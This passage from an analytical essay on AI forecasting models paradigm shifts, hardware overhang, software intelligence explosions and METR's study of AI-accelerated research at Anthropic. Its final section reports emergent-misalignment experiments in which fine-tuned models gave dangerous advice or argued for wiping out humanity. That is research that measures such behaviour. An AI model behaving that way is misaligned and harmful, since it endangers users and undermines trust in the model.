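If exactly one of them can ever reach the milestone, and each percentage assumes that it is the one that can, the answer is a weighted average:

P = w·F₁ + (1 − w)·F₂

F₁ and F₂ are the two probabilities, and w is the chance that the present paradigm is the right one. If w is 0.8, P is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the two weights are equal, P is 0.40.

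If either paradigm can reach the milestone, and their chances are independent, AI misses the 2030 date only if both fail:

P = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) = 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73

Taking new paradigms seriously therefore lowers the forecast from 70% to 58% in one case and raises it to 73% in the other. The claim that AI may need a new paradigm makes the forecast date later, while the claim that a new paradigm may get there first makes it earlier. LeCun and Byrnes make the first claim. Yudkowsky makes both, and an imaginary opponent in his essay objects that he can't call an estimate meaningless and also too late. He answers that these are separate judgments, one about the method and the other based on his own view of AI.

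A more realistic calculation combines the two cases. Present designs may or may not be able to reach the milestone, and a new one may come along either way. If v is the chance that present designs can get there at all, then

P = 1 − (1 − v·F₁)(1 − F₂)

With v at 0.8, this gives 60% for 2030. The table adds a later date, for which the forecaster gives the present paradigm 85% and a new one 50%:

| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2040 |
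|---|---|---|
| Exactly one can work, weights of 80% and 20% | 58% | 78% |
| Exactly one can work, equal weights | 40% | 68% |
| Either can work, independently | 73% | 93% |
| 80% chance that present designs can work, and a new one may come anyway | 60% | 84% |

The last row is the best default because nobody has given a good reason to think that only one design can reach a milestone.

The assumption that the two paradigms succeed independently is also doubtful. A shortage of chips would delay both, and AI that speeds up research would help both. But the new paradigm could also be more likely to succeed if the present one failed, because companies would put far more effort into alternatives if language models stalled. The 73% for 2030 would fall to 70% if the new paradigm succeeded only in worlds where the present one did too, and rise to 80% if it succeeded only where the present one failed.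 For 2040, the range is 85% to 100%, so the assumption matters more for later dates.

### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

These weights mean little until the forecaster decides what counts as a new paradigm. Reasoning models are a good test case because people still disagree about whether they count as one.

Reasoning models are still Transformers, and developers still begin by training them to predict text, so the scaling laws for that stage continue to apply. But the time horizon started to grow faster. Someone who had assumed it doubled every seven months, when it really doubled every four, would after two years have predicted a horizon a sixth as long as the real one. Their forecast would not have reached the real length until 18 months later.

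Alexander doesn't think this is the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind, and suspects it was too small to matter much in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude of compute. That seems right for Biological Anchors. But for anyone extrapolating time horizons, reasoning models were a change of paradigm in the sense used here, because the old trend no longer held. Forecasters should therefore say which trend a new design would have to break before they count it as a new paradigm.

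The choice also affects how we judge old predictions. In 2021 Yudkowsky mostly expected the GPT design, trained with the methods of the time, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Today's models are far better than that, but they have also been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so his defenders could say that nobody has tested the prediction as he stated it. Similarly, if the first AGI were a Transformer that keeps updating itself while in use, both LeCun's supporters and his critics could claim to have been right. A forecaster can avoid such disputes by classifying these borderline cases in advance.

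### Setting the weights

The history of AI gives a rough idea of how often paradigms change. Alexander lists neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In one common version, the chance of it lasting at least t more years is T/(T + t).

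Counting from the Transformer, T is 9, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The result depends heavily on which advance the forecaster counts from:

| Most recent change of paradigm | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 20% |
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
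| Reasoning models (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |

These are the chances of a discovery, and a discovery alone may not be enough to reach the milestone. Suppose an advance as large as the Transformer has a 31% chance of appearing by 2030 and, if it appears, a one-in-three chance of leading to the milestone by that date. The chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 through a new paradigm is then about 10%, the figure used in the earlier example.

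Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously. He also argues that companies won't risk switching away from language models while these keep improving with scale. If both are true, promising alternatives would accumulate without anyone training them at full size.

Recent results should also change the weights, but only to the extent that people who doubted present designs expected different results, as many of the panelists asked about the Millennium Prize problems did. Suppose someone gave even odds that present designs could produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, and thought the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was three times as likely if they could than if they couldn't. After the proof, that person's odds should be 3 to 1, or 75%.

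The same proof is weaker evidence against LeCun, who says language models are good at mathematics. However, he said this in October 2026, when their ability was already clear, so his theory shouldn't get much credit for predicting it. In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how a simple idea might elude brilliant people for a very long time. The problem was solved 17 months later, which suggests that hard problems may not stay unsolved for as long as they used to. If so, new paradigms would also arrive sooner.

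The weights should also depend on the milestone. LeCun's main objection concerns the physical world, which matters a lot for HLMI but hardly at all for an Automated Coder. At the end of 2026, a reasonable forecaster might put the chance that present designs can eventually reach the milestone at about 90% for an Automated Coder and 60% for HLMI. These figures are judgments, and someone who finds LeCun's argument more convincing could defend 40% for HLMI.

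Current designs could also matter by helping researchers find the designs that replace them. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never master the physical world, HLMI could come soon after a Superhuman AI Researcher invents something that does. Byrnes rejects this because he expects language models to remain research tools comparable to a search engine or a programming library. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against his view, but only partial evidence, because speeding up work on existing models may be much easier than inventing a different kind.

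### Why a late change could be fast

If a new paradigm arrives late, it will find an enormous number of chips already in place. Forecasters call this a *hardware overhang*: more computing power exists than the new method needs, so nobody has to wait for data centers. The milestone then arrives at

T = max(d + s, c)

where d is the date of the discovery, s is the time needed to develop the method, and c is the date when enough compute is available.

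Suppose the method takes two years to develop and 10^28 FLOP to reach the milestone, and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. If researchers discover it when the largest run is 10^25 FLOP, they have to wait five years for enough compute. If they discover it when the largest run is 10^28 FLOP, they need only the two years of development. In the second case, abilities that would have appeared gradually over five years as compute grew could all appear in the time it takes to go from a small test to a full-sized run.

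Alexander makes a similar point about the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT. Companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. The overhang would be far greater on Byrnes's figures. A thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a cluster capable of a 10^27 FLOP run could train 50,000 systems with that much compute each in the time the single run would take.

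The main counter-argument is that new methods start out weak. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers would have an inefficient version of the new method long before they had a good one, and would probably combine it with language models. Progress might then continue the old trend or depart from it only somewhat. He expects that, well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a huge cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. He also notes that today's language models took many years of work to reach their present level, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

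Greenblatt uses Go to estimate roughly how much compute it takes to pass through the human range. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, he estimates that going from a skilled player to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. A large overhang could supply that increase at once. But he expects slower gains in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. By his definitions the gap is 5.5 standard deviations, so closing it at that rate would take about 40,000 times as much compute. If compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms didn't improve, that would take more than seven years.

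Byrnes answers that the weak stage will happen but hardly anyone will notice it. Language models are already so capable that a new kind of system will look useless until it can do something they can't, and he thinks its developers will have solved nearly all the hard problems by then. This is a good reason to expect little public warning. It is less convincing about takeoff speed, because a system could surpass language models at one valuable task and still have flaws elsewhere that take years to fix.

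The overhang makes long delays for lack of chips unlikely. How quickly the new method would improve depends mostly on the development time s, which the history of Go and of language models suggests is more likely to be years than weeks. Alexander's guess that a new paradigm would start at the level language models had reached and improve at the same rate is a sensible middle case. However, the Transformer improved faster with scale than the LSTM did, so the next design could improve faster than the Transformer.

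### Observations that should move the weights

Forecasters who write down in advance which results would change the weights are less likely to explain those results away later. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long timelines if AI completes, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either result would also be a reason to give present designs more weight, if the systems were still language models.

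| Observation | Which way it should move the weights |
|---|---|
| A language model works at one company for months and learns the job as a new employee would | Strongly toward present designs |
| A robot controlled by a language model learns unfamiliar physical tasks in a few hours | Toward present designs, especially for HLMI |
| Several companies increase training compute tenfold and see much less improvement than their scaling laws predicted | Toward a new paradigm |
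| Scores on checkable tasks keep rising for two years while work that needs judgment hardly improves | Toward a new paradigm |
| A carefully tuned new architecture has a larger scaling exponent than the Transformer over a thousandfold range of compute | Toward a new paradigm, and an earlier date |
| A small group's system does something valuable that no language model can, with very little compute | Strongly toward Byrnes's view, including a fast takeoff |

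A disappointing model from a single company should count as only weak evidence for Byrnes's view, since bad data or a failed training run could also explain it. The absence of an impressive rival to language models isn't much evidence against him either, because he expects the successor to look unimportant until a year or two before superintelligence, or even less. The strongest evidence against him would be continued success by language models at the open-ended projects he thinks they can't do, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

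## Estimating takeoff speed

Once AI does most AI research, each improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce. An *intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress driven by this feedback, and it is software-only if it happens without more chips. Most models of takeoff focus on software because a company can use a better AI for research almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years to build.

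### The basic feedback model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set out a simple model of the feedback. One way to write it is

S = R^r

dR/dt = k·S

S is software efficiency, or how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do compared with a reference date. R is cumulative research input, or all the research effort so far. The exponent r is the *returns to software research*, the number of times S doubles each time R doubles. The second equation assumes that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of chips, so software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research.

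For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before it. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, for example, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. Starting from a first doubling of 6 months, ten doublings go like this:

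| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, but nobody knows how many doublings separate one milestone from another. Greenblatt roughly estimates that crossing the human range requires a 40,000-fold efficiency gain, or about 15 doublings. The five extra doublings add only 8 months if r is 1.2, but more than 20 years if r is 0.8. So the number of doublings between milestones matters much less when progress is accelerating.

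These times count only software progress. If training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, effective compute would double ten times in about five years even without better software. With r below 1, takeoff therefore goes roughly as fast as companies can add chips, and need not take decades.

The model also gives impossible results at the fast end. With r at 1.2, it predicts infinitely many doublings within 55 months, but no program can be infinitely efficient, so r has to fall at some point. Training time also limits how quickly doublings can happen. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a leading training run can take three months or more. Doublings of eight days would be possible only with a training recipe that lets developers keep upgrading the same model instead of training a new one.

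### Why r depends on design

Davidson explains a common way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Both rates are logarithmic, so if research input doubles every year and efficiency grows 2.5-fold, r is ln 2.5/ln 2, or 1.3. The 80% range suggested earlier for pretraining efficiency was 1.5-fold to 5-fold a year. With the same growth in research input, r is 0.58 at the low end of that range and 2.3 at the high end. If the first doubling takes 6 months in both cases, ten doublings take more than a century with the lower r and 18 months with the higher one.

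Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. That result depends on the starting speed as well as on r. If the first doubling takes 6 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after 19 months when r is 1.9, but after 50 months when r is 1.2.

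All of these estimates come from past designs, but r can change because it depends on how many good ideas remain for the architectures and training recipes that researchers are working on. Suppose r is 1.2 for five doublings and then drops to 0.8 because the best ideas for improving Transformers have run out. Ten doublings then take 67 months, instead of 38 if r had stayed at 1.2. If r instead starts at 0.8 and a new architecture raises it to 1.2 after five doublings, the ten doublings take 77 months instead of 148. A forecaster who draws one value of r for the whole takeoff leaves out both possibilities.

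The estimates may also be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Some algorithms save more compute in larger runs, so part of the measured progress came from training runs getting bigger. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson imagines a company that trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match that model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. With only 10^25 FLOP, the amount used in 2025, they would have looked 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson considers this effect small, but it lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.9 would still be well above 1 after the correction, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, and the explosion would die out.

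### Whether a shortage of compute stops the feedback

Researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need chips. If AI multiplied research labor a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, a lot of that labor might have nothing to do but wait for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics for the combined research effort F:

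F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labor (human and AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. With equal weights and fixed compute, more labor has these effects:

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor |
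|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 266-fold |

If σ is below 1, research effort is capped however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and quickly enough that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. If σ is above 1, compute doesn't prevent an explosion, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

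One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and suggests that labor and compute can easily replace each other.

But leading models also became much larger over those years, and an experiment on a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to full scale. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

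The two estimates use the same 27 yearly observations and differ only in what they assume researchers need in order to learn from an experiment. The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-scale experiments the same in every year, although the lower estimate depends on that number. They warn that the lower estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

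The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that good researchers learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that people can already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research might improve the methods. But if everyone can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments, and research effort still has a ceiling. To keep raising that ceiling, AI researchers would have to get better at extrapolating as they become more capable. It is hard to predict even which of two normalization layouts will work better at scale, which suggests that extrapolation could improve a lot, but that improving it won't be easy.

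Ryan Greenblatt uses a middle position, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the AI workforce on fixed chips then raises research effort only 1.46-fold, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. The effect on takeoff is large:

| r | Ten doublings if labor is enough | Ten doublings with Greenblatt's exponents |
|---|---|---|
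| 0.8 | 148 months | 102 years |
| 1 | 60 months | 30 years |
| 1.2 | 38 months | 14 years |
| 2 | 20 months | 52 months |

Progress now accelerates only if r is above 1.8, which is close to the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. So limited compute can prevent an explosion even if it isn't an absolute bottleneck.

Chips are also needed for training and for running the AI researchers themselves, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of compute for these uses as possible bottlenecks. Some algorithms may also be impossible to find without larger runs. If an idea helps only above 10^27 FLOP, a company that can't afford such a run may test it at 10^26, see no benefit and abandon it.

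### Research that AI can only partly do

The basic model starts when AI does all the research, but most of a takeoff forecast concerns the period before that. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, from which most later ones derive, describes this earlier period. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The automated tasks, together with human work and compute for experiments, produce better software, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks.

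In this model, takeoff is the time between AI being able to do 20% of tasks and being able to do 100%. Suppose getting from 20% to 100% requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Takeoff would last four years if AI didn't speed up progress, or two if it doubled the average rate. The estimate of how much more compute is needed is largely a judgment about how future designs will turn compute into abilities.

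Tasks that people still do can slow the whole research process. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% instantly, research would be ten times as fast. AI also helps with tasks it can't complete alone, so the speedup comes earlier than this calculation suggests.

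Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways AI can improve. It can take over more tasks, and it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Based on recent data, he thinks AI is probably taking over tasks quickly enough, but growth in work per chip is so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side. An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, so the difficulty of measuring algorithmic progress also makes takeoff harder to forecast.

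### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's current model, first released in late 2025, treats coding separately from *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Automating coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of chips. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it still helps when chips are scarce.

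The first of the model's three stages estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts for changes in the growth of compute and labor, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that longer horizons become easier to reach. The second stage runs from that date to the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is at the start, and how quickly that taste improves.

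In the third stage, AI does all the research, as in the basic model. Whether doublings get shorter depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. One milestone in this stage is superintelligence, which the modelers define as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. The stage ends only when AI levels off at the limits of intelligence.

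Only some of the model's numbers come from data:

| Part of the model | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Past growth of time horizons | METR's measurements |
| Future growth of compute | Past growth, with judgments about when it slows |
| Time horizon that an Automated Coder needs | Judgment |
| AI's research taste, and how fast it improves | Largely judgment |
| How research ability translates into ability at other work | A very rough guess |

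The first two rows matter most for the date of an Automated Coder, and the last two matter most for takeoff. The model is therefore less well supported on takeoff, which is where its most dramatic results come from. When the model was released, Kokotajlo said he trusted it less for takeoff speeds than for timelines.

With Lifland's 2025 settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. Raising the three-year figure by 17 points is a reasonable response to a known gap, but no data determined the size of the increase. The new version of the model also put the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, mostly because of a change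 in how it modeled AI's help with research, and less because of new evidence.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first serious attempt by an outside group to measure this feedback from inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

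METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out, especially at the low end. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

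METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the rate of improvement to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

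Readers can't check the most important steps, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be valuable for forecasting takeoff, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Forecasters therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment, which I would not treat as equivalent to published data.

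### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation to argue that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

AI capabilities depend on both training compute and software, and growth in training compute did not speed up. If each normally adds one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, software must improve three times as fast, adding three orders of magnitude, to double the total from two to four. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration.

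Software progress depends on experiments as well as labor. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments grows as before, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, so a 2-fold to 3-fold speedup requires a 4-fold to 9-fold increase in labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labor to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore estimates that labor has to increase about 10-fold, though she says much more or less is plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

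The middle step depends heavily on the form of the model. Labor has to rise 3.5-fold to 7.4-fold with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, but 10-fold to 39-fold with an exponent of 0.3. Cotra's number agrees with employees' reports, which gives it some support, but employees have probably overestimated their speedup before.

If better models speed up researchers again, and the faster research produces still better models, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on the feedback getting stronger with each round, which a single doubling of the pace does not show.

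### What the study can show about r

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links, which extend the basic model in a useful way. Suppose AI research labor grows as S^m, and research effort grows as labor^a when compute is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a·m) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if

r·a·m > 1

The basic model sets both a and m to 1. Greenblatt's exponents give a = 0.55. But m could be greater than 1, because better software can make researchers more skilled as well as more numerous. With r = 1.2 and a = 0.55, ten doublings take 14 years if m = 1 and 2.5 years if m = 2.

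Davidson thinks the study is most informative about m, since a moderate rise in capabilities came with a large rise in research labor. He also thinks it is some evidence for a higher value of a, because progress doubled without running into a compute shortage. That counts against very low elasticities. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double research effort, and Cotra's reasoning suggests that software progress has already sped up by at least that much. But the study can't rule out a bottleneck that appears later. In the table of elasticities, σ of 1 and σ of 2 give similar results after a tenfold increase in labor but differ eightfold after a thousandfold one. Davidson raised his estimate of r only slightly.

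A forecaster who extrapolates m from a period like this could greatly overestimate it. Some of the increase in labor came from AI taking over tasks that people used to do, and AI can take over each task only once. After full automation, m will depend only on how much better and more numerous the AI researchers become.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the figure of 80%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this extra compute, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration was below 50%. METR's finding concerns training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments, so it doesn't contradict him. Davidson assumes that only labor accelerated. If Tadepalli is right, the study is weaker evidence that research can speed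 up on a fixed number of chips, which a software-only explosion requires.

Nostalgebraist doubts that feedback caused the acceleration at all. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so it may have come from the same change in training, adopted later. This would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since some of them had already sped up. METR saw internal evidence that he did not, which is a good reason to think AI played some part, but the public data fit his explanation about as well as the feedback explanation.

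The next year or two should help distinguish these explanations. Progress would stay at about twice its old rate if a new training recipe caused a one-time speedup, but would keep accelerating if strong feedback were the cause. In the basic model, the second doubling takes 7.1 months if r is 0.8 and 5.3 months if r is 1.2, a difference that is easy to miss in data as noisy as METR's. The gap is much larger by the sixth doubling, which takes 14 months if r is 0.8 and 3.4 months if r is 1.2.

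### Turning this into a forecast

Since the evidence doesn't settle either r or the importance of compute, a takeoff forecast should consider several possibilities for each. For example, a forecast could give equal weight to the four values of r in the tables and to the columns with and without Greenblatt's exponents. The probability that software alone achieves ten doublings within five years is then 50% overall, 75% if labor is enough, and 25% with Greenblatt's exponents. More precise estimates of r would not remove the difference between the last two figures, because it comes from the form of the model.

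The whole takeoff should be faster than these figures, because compute will probably keep growing and better AI will help companies use it. Davidson expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates further. Growth that would have taken five years would then take about two.

Companies already have much of the data that would narrow the range of estimates. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would help estimate both r and the effect of compute. Davidson wants companies to also train models using their newest methods but only the previous year's amount of compute, to show how much of the measured gain would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing.

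## Carrying design uncertainty into risk estimates

The design of a future AI system affects both when it arrives and how it behaves. A forecaster who estimates the date and the danger separately, then multiplies them, can therefore get the wrong answer even if both estimates are correct.

### Combining the date with the danger

Suppose two designs could be the first to reach some dangerous milestone:

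| | Chance of being first | Arrives by 2030, if first | Serious harm on arrival | Harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 70% | 60% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Design B | 30% | 20% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Both together | 100% | 48% | 19% | 6.6% |

The last column multiplies the other three within each design and adds the results:

P = w_A·F_A·h_A + w_B·F_B·h_B

Here w is the weight of a design, F its chance of arriving by 2030 if it comes first, and h the chance that it does serious harm when it arrives. Multiplying the average F (48%) by the average h (19%) gives 9.1%, which is more than a third too high because the average h gives design B its full weight, even though most of the systems that arrive by 2030 have the safer design A.

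With two designs, the correct answer is the product of the averages plus w_A·w_B·(F_A − F_B)·(h_A − h_B), which is −2.5 percentage points in this example. Multiplying the averages gives the correct answer only if both designs have the same timing or the same danger.

If one of the two designs eventually arrives, the risk per arrival is about 14% before 2030 and 24% afterwards. The risk rises because design B becomes more likely to come first if nothing has arrived by 2030, and its weight increases from 30% to 46%. Each design's own risk stays the same. The extra years might also help safety researchers, but they would have to cut each design's risk by 42% to keep the risk per arrival at 14%.

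A Monte Carlo simulation can handle all this if it first draws a design, then draws both the date and the behavior from that design's distributions. The hard part is estimating h for a design nobody has built. The best available evidence comes from experiments on how training changes the behavior of existing models.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is harmful behavior that spreads far beyond the narrow task on which a model was trained. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued for wiping out humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting,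 and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, where they found the same effect, and with 12 open models. They trained each open model twice with different random seeds, and measured how much worse the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy on a ten-point alignment scale:

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
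| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

Only two models showed the effect with both seeds. The line between the groups is unclear, because Llama's 0.99 was not statistically significant but Qwen's 1.02 was. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. The correlation rose to 0.90 when Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison with medical training data instead of code.

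The link with size does not appear in every study. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets, including several kinds of harmful advice, and found no clear relationship. The models scored from 0.001 to 0.565 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behavior. The most susceptible was a Ministral model with only 14 billion parameters, although it lost some ability in training, which may account for part of its score. None of the eight had more than 70 billion parameters, so the study can't rule out a size effect among very large models.

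The least susceptible model, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual architecture that uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. It may have been harder to change with the training method that Domingues and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that this architecture is safer. The method adjusted only part of each model, and in this one it left most of the machinery that combines information across positions untouched. They also used one seed per combination, so they couldn't measure variation between runs.

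A single rate of misbehavior can hide large differences between models. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight kinds of harmful behavior. A forecaster therefore has to specify which harm h refers to, because a design might be unlikely to give dangerous advice but quite likely to deceive its users.

The form of the training data matters as well as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the substance. Changing the format in this way cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity to form. They trained a model on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again.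 Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of harmful advice had little effect, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

Earlier training can matter too. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of a misaligned version of the tasks a model saw in pretraining. Greater exposure made misalignment on a hard task spread further, raising the ratio from about 0.20 to 0.37, but had little effect on an easy task.

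Some of this variation is predictable. Li and colleagues measured how far test questions were from the training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A developer could make this measurement before training, but a forecaster in 2026 can't make it for a system that will arrive in 2032, because neither the original model nor the data exists yet.

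### Reward-seeking

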